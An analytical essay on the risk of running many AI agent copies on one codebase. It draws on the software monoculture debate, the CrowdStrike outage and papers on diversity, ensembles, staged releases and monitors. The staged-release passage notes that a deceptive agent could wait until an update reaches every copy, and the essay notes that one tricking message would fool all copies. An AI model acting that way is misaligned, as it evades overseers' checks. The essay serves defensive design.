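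It could also spend the $700,000 on a second analysis of the codebase it already has. If the new analysts find half of the remaining flaws, the chance of failure falls from 1% to 0.5%, which saves $5 million in direct losses on average and halves the chance of the extra harm. At β = 0.3, a second codebase is better than a second analysis only if H exceeds about $2.6 billion. If the new analysts have mostly the same blind spots as the old ones and find only a tenth of the remaining flaws, a second codebase is better once H exceeds about $170 million.

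### The debate over software monocultures

Computer security experts argued over the same choice in the 2000s, when most of the world's personal computers ran Microsoft Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) called this dominance a danger to society. The report, published by a trade association that had warned against Microsoft's power during the US antitrust case, blamed the sameness of computers for the speed of Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine). Nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities, so the worms could spread with little guesswork about their targets.

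Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversification. A spare computer protects against random faults such as a broken disk, but a worm that infects the first computer will infect an identical spare too. They wanted governments to ensure that no operating system ran on more than 50% of the computers in any critical industry or in government itself. In the calculation above, a 50% cap helps against total failure but doesn't help an industry that cannot survive the loss of half its computers.

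They also worried that a vendor could use an early form of hardware attestation, then called trusted computing, to make its email program connect only to its own servers, and present this as a safety measure. Agents that deal only with attested copies of themselves could shut out competitors in the same way.

Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, called the extra risk of a popular product the "monoculture penalty". Attackers prefer common products, and an infection spreads faster when most of the machines it reaches are vulnerable. In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (2005), an essay in the magazine *;login:*, Geer wrote that an organisation can either accept uniformity to manage risk consistently or avoid it to survive an attack. He noted that about 30% of laptops at security conferences were Macs and about 35% ran Linux, so a worm had almost no chance of spreading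 through the audience.

In his ACM Queue essay *The Evolution of Security*, Geer described the choice as a trade-off in which an organisation minimises the combined cost of protection and failure. He cited simulations at George Mason University in which the risk of general collapse jumped once about 40% of computers were alike. Staying below that level takes at least three codebases.

Geer also cited honeybees, whose queens mate with about 12 males on average. In an experiment, genetically mixed colonies caught a disease as often as uniform ones, but more of their workers survived on average, and the results varied less. In the ten-codebase calculation, diversity reduces the variation in losses but not the average, because the calculation assumes that a failing copy doesn't affect the others. If failures spread from copy to copy, a mixed population could also lower the average loss.

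The opposing case came from a workshop on the US Air Force's plan to run nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, divides attacks into three classes:

| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of uniform software |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | Mistakes in how somebody set up a machine | Helps, because experts can set up one configuration carefully |
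| Technology attack | Errors in the software itself | Hurts, because every machine has the same errors |
| Trust attack | Machines that trust one another too much | Helps, because attackers have fewer kinds of machine to try |

The workshop's participants believed configuration attacks were the most common, though they had no data to confirm it. They advised the Air Force to use uniform software and add artificial diversity beneath it. Windows Vista, for example, placed parts of the operating system at random locations in memory. Users saw the same software everywhere, but an attack that relied on a fixed location would usually fail. Birman and Schneider (2009) called this combination "a very sensible defense" in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*.

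Random changes to a program typically turn a takeover into a crash, which is little help to someone who needs the machine to keep running, and they work only with some probability. The workshop also found that real diversity can help an attacker if machines trust one another. If breaking into one of ten codebases opens the way to the other nine, the 9.6% chance that at least one fails becomes the chance that all ten fail, which is almost ten times the chance of total failure with one codebase.

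Bruce Schneier (not Fred Schneider), who co-wrote the 2003 report, later changed his mind on several points. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he observes that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. He also argues that one system secured by experts is much safer than two systems run by less expert staff.

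Losing this expertise can cost much more than the analysis. Suppose the firm knows its second codebase less well, so the chance of a missed flaw there is 2% instead of 1%. With half the copies on each, the average direct loss rises from $10 million to $15 million. At β = 0.3, H then has to exceed about $830 million instead of $101 million.

Schneier adds that two systems are "little better than one", noting that potato farmers in South America protect their crops by growing hundreds of varieties. The calculation partly supports him. At β = 0.3, two codebases remove most of the risk of total failure, but a failure in either one can still bring down half the population.

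The right number of codebases may also depend on who uses the software. Rosenzweig (2021), in *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, considers the risk manageable for most systems but a threat to national security when government agencies all use the same software. H is probably much higher for a government than for most firms.

### What the CrowdStrike outage added

The debate of the 2000s was mostly about attackers, but the security company CrowdStrike caused a worldwide outage on July 19, 2024 without any attacker being involved. It sent out a faulty update to its Falcon sensor, a program that watches computers for signs of attack, and the update crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024).

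The update contained rules for detecting a new kind of attack. The rule format had 21 fields, but the program that applied the rules supplied only 20 values. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), several rounds of testing missed the mismatch, partly because the test rules and the first deployed rules accepted any value in field 21. The faulty July rule was the first that needed the missing value, and the sensor crashed trying to read it.

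CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* explains why the company trusted its July update. The rule format had passed a stress test by March 5, and four sets of rules had worked as expected in March and April. A separate checking program also approved the July rules because of a bug. CrowdStrike had reused the results of earlier tests for an input they didn't cover.

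This was neither a configuration attack nor a technology attack, and the remedies of the 2000s would have done little against it. Random memory layouts turn takeovers into crashes, which doesn't help when the crashes are the damage. Schneier's mix of different firewalls and antivirus programs would not have stopped an update that came through a trusted channel. Running a second operating system would have helped, since the faulty update was for the Windows version of the sensor. A slower release would also have helped, because the flaw became obvious as soon as machines received the update.

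The outage also shows that the extra harm depends heavily on what an organisation can still do until its systems recover. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were online again by July 29, ten days after the outage began.

### Copies that learn to act differently

Artificial diversity can also apply to what agents do. *The Clone Game* (2026) studies agents that choose repeatedly among a fixed set of actions and learn which ones work best. It proves that the agents can do well by the usual measures, earning the highest possible total payoff with no agent able to gain by switching alone, while every agent takes the same action and a single attack works on all of them.

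The paper's main measure is collision, or how often agents choose the same action. It proves that collision equals the expected rate at which an attack on one agent's action also works on others. It compares a new learning rule, Ecological Mirror Descent, with a standard one, Hedge, which makes an action more likely the better it has performed. The new rule adds a bonus for actions that few other agents are using and gives each agent an anonymous "private niche".

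| Average over six simple games | Hedge | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | .613 | .472 |
| Collision | .569 | .430 |
| Welfare (total payoff) | 100% | 94% of Hedge's |

The new rule lowers an attack's chance of success by 14.1 percentage points and reduces the agents' payoff by 6%. If an attacker attacks in every round, the rule is worth using when a successful attack destroys more than about 43% of a round's payoff (0.06 / 0.141). If the attacker attacks once in ten rounds, a successful attack has to destroy more than four rounds' worth.

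Copies may need this kind of push because they don't diverge on their own. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *The Symmetry Trap*, prove that identical agents that learn by small adjustments stay identical, and often end up with an outcome worse for all of them than another they could have reached.

In principle, one analysis could cover a whole population that uses the new rule, because the agents share the rule and differ only in what they do. But most of the evidence comes from simple games with fixed payoffs, plus one test in which conditions change. Agents built on large language models may respond differently. If the analysts missed a flaw in the rule, every agent would have it. The method also works only where several actions are good enough. An agent that should repay a debt, for example, can't choose a rarer action for the sake of variety.

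### A defence of uniformity

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan defend shared algorithms and reject the claim that such algorithms exclude more people. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that showed how a shared hiring algorithm can do harm.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* gives an example in which two firms each hire one of three applicants. If the firms share an algorithm, a given applicant ends up without a job in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. If each firm uses its own, the same applicant ends up without a job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings. Both fractions equal one third because two of the three applicants are hired either way, though sharing an algorithm may change which two.

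This argument doesn't carry over to the trust game. A bad ranking can do only limited damage when the number of jobs is fixed, but a missed flaw can empty every account. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their conclusion depends on such limits, which film prizes, for instance, lack, because juries that all used one ranking could all give their prize to the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

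Their argument about accuracy is more relevant. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 applicants whose quality the firms could only estimate. Separate algorithms did better than one ordinary shared algorithm because together they drew on more information. An ensemble that averaged all the separate estimates did best because every decision used all of that information.

The firm with 10,000 agents could use an ensemble of three codebases that vote on every payment, so that an agent fails only when at least two of the three fail. At β = 0.3, the chance of this is about 0.31%, which reduces the average direct loss from $10 million to $3.1 million. The two further analyses cost $1.4 million, so the ensemble saves about $5.5 million, even without counting any extra harm. At β = 0.8, it saves only about $0.6 million. Spreading the agents over three codebases that don't vote would leave the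 average loss at $10 million.

The defence thus holds up well in this calculation, but three things could upset it:

- The firm pays for three models on every decision, and the running costs could exceed the savings. Hedden and Raghavan themselves warn that an ensemble may have to repeat all the work of its components.
- Every copy also runs the program that counts the votes. If this program had its own 1% chance of a missed flaw, the chance of total failure would rise to about 1.3%, worse than with one codebase. It has to be simple enough for a proof.
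- Agents can easily vote on whether to approve a payment. It is much harder to combine three different negotiating positions or three versions of a contract.

Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of exploration perhaps the strongest objection to uniformity. If everybody relies on the same record of past results, a good option that has bad luck early on may never be tried again. They prove that groups that keep separate records are more likely to identify the better of two options in the long run. A firm that runs only one codebase likewise learns little about how the alternatives behave in its own business. Running a small share of its agents on another codebase would give it that evidence, but the firm would have to analyze that codebase too.

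### What each remedy does to a reusable verdict

The next table uses simple arithmetic to compare the remedies for the same firm. The assumptions are β = 0.3 between suppliers and 0.8 between variants of one model, a staged release that exposes half of all flaws among the first 100 copies, and a monitor that misses 20% of the agent's flaws.

| Remedy | The existing verdict | Extra cost of analysis | Chance that all copies fail | Average direct loss |
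|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Covers every copy | none | 1% | $10 million |
| Second supplier | Covers half the copies | $700,000 | 0.3% | $10 million |
| Retrained variant | Covers half the copies, and part of it carries over | $119,000 | 0.8% | $10 million |
| Three codebases that vote | Covers one vote in three | $1.4 million | 0.31% | $3.1 million |
| Staged release | Covers every copy | none | 0.5% | $5 million |
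| Monitor from another model family | Covers every copy | $700,000 | 0.2% | $2 million |
| Tested fallback | Covers every copy | depends on the fallback | 1% | $10 million, with less extra harm |

Adding a second supplier doubles the analysis cost per copy from $70 to $140, because each verdict covers only half the copies. Having different suppliers is also weak evidence that the two codebases are independent. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can share, including training data, the original model, tools and the way they check results. Of these, changing the vendor addresses only the training method and part of the model's ancestry. Conventional analysis programs and formal proofs differ more from a language model than another language model does, but only for the kinds of flaw they cover.

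A verdict on a program can still hold for randomized variants if the changes don't affect behaviour. *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (2019), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, explains that no generic exploit then works on every machine, so attackers have to plant a variant they know in advance or steal the target's variant and study it. Windows Vista randomizes memory locations when a program starts, so the file on disk and its hash don't change. Variants that differ on disk each need their own hash. But none of this changes a language model's replies, so a message that tricks one copy into paying a thief will trick the others too.

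Retraining the model with a different random seed does change its replies. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask when several models trained on one dataset will all be wrong about the same case. Training more models on the same data makes a joint error exponentially less likely if the errors come mostly from the random seed, but it hardly helps if they come from gaps in the data.

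Suppose one customer in 1,000 has an unusual kind of account. A training set of 1,000 customers has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing no such account. Every model trained on that set may then make the same mistake. With 5,000 customers, the chance falls to about 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, only more data can reduce this kind of joint error.

A retrained model is also a new codebase that needs new tests. If these again cost 17% of a full analysis, or $119,000, then at β = 0.8 the retrained model is worth its cost once H exceeds about $60 million, compared with $101 million for a second supplier. But it removes much less of the risk, so the second supplier is the better choice once H exceeds about $117 million.

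A staged release sends an update to a few copies first, and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, CrowdStrike adopted this after its outage, and now releases updates to successively larger groups and withdraws them if problems appear. If the firm's first group has 100 copies and the flaw shows up there, the firm loses $10 million instead of $1 billion.

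A staged release needs no second codebase and limits the damage from a wrong verdict, but it only catches flaws that cause trouble early. An attacker or a deceptive agent can wait until the update has reached everyone. CrowdStrike's mismatch caused no trouble in the March and April releases, so staging those releases would not have found it. Two versions also run side by side during a staged release, so the firm needs a valid verdict on both, and exact-match programs from different versions would defect on each other.

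A monitor watches the agents and stops suspicious actions before they take effect. The monitor should come from a different model family than the agents, because a similar model would tend to share their blind spots. Gradient Institute also suggests human review and rule-based checks.

In the table, a monitor does more than a second supplier for the same price, because it can prevent losses rather than only spread them out. But the same monitor runs alongside every copy, so it is a monoculture too. CrowdStrike's sensor was a monitor, and its failure stopped the computers it was meant to protect. A safer design would hold large payments when the monitor fails and let the agents continue with everything else.

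A tested fallback reduces the extra harm from a failure but not the chance of one. It might be a small, conventional program that lets customers withdraw their money, or staff who can make urgent payments by hand. Suppose a total failure would cause $500 million in extra harm, and the fallback cuts this to $50 million. The fallback is worth $4.5 million on average (1% of $450 million). It also lowers the value of a second codebase at β = 0.3 from about $3.5 million to about $350,000, half of what analysing that codebase costs. But the fallback must not run on the same model as the agents, and the firm has to practise using it.
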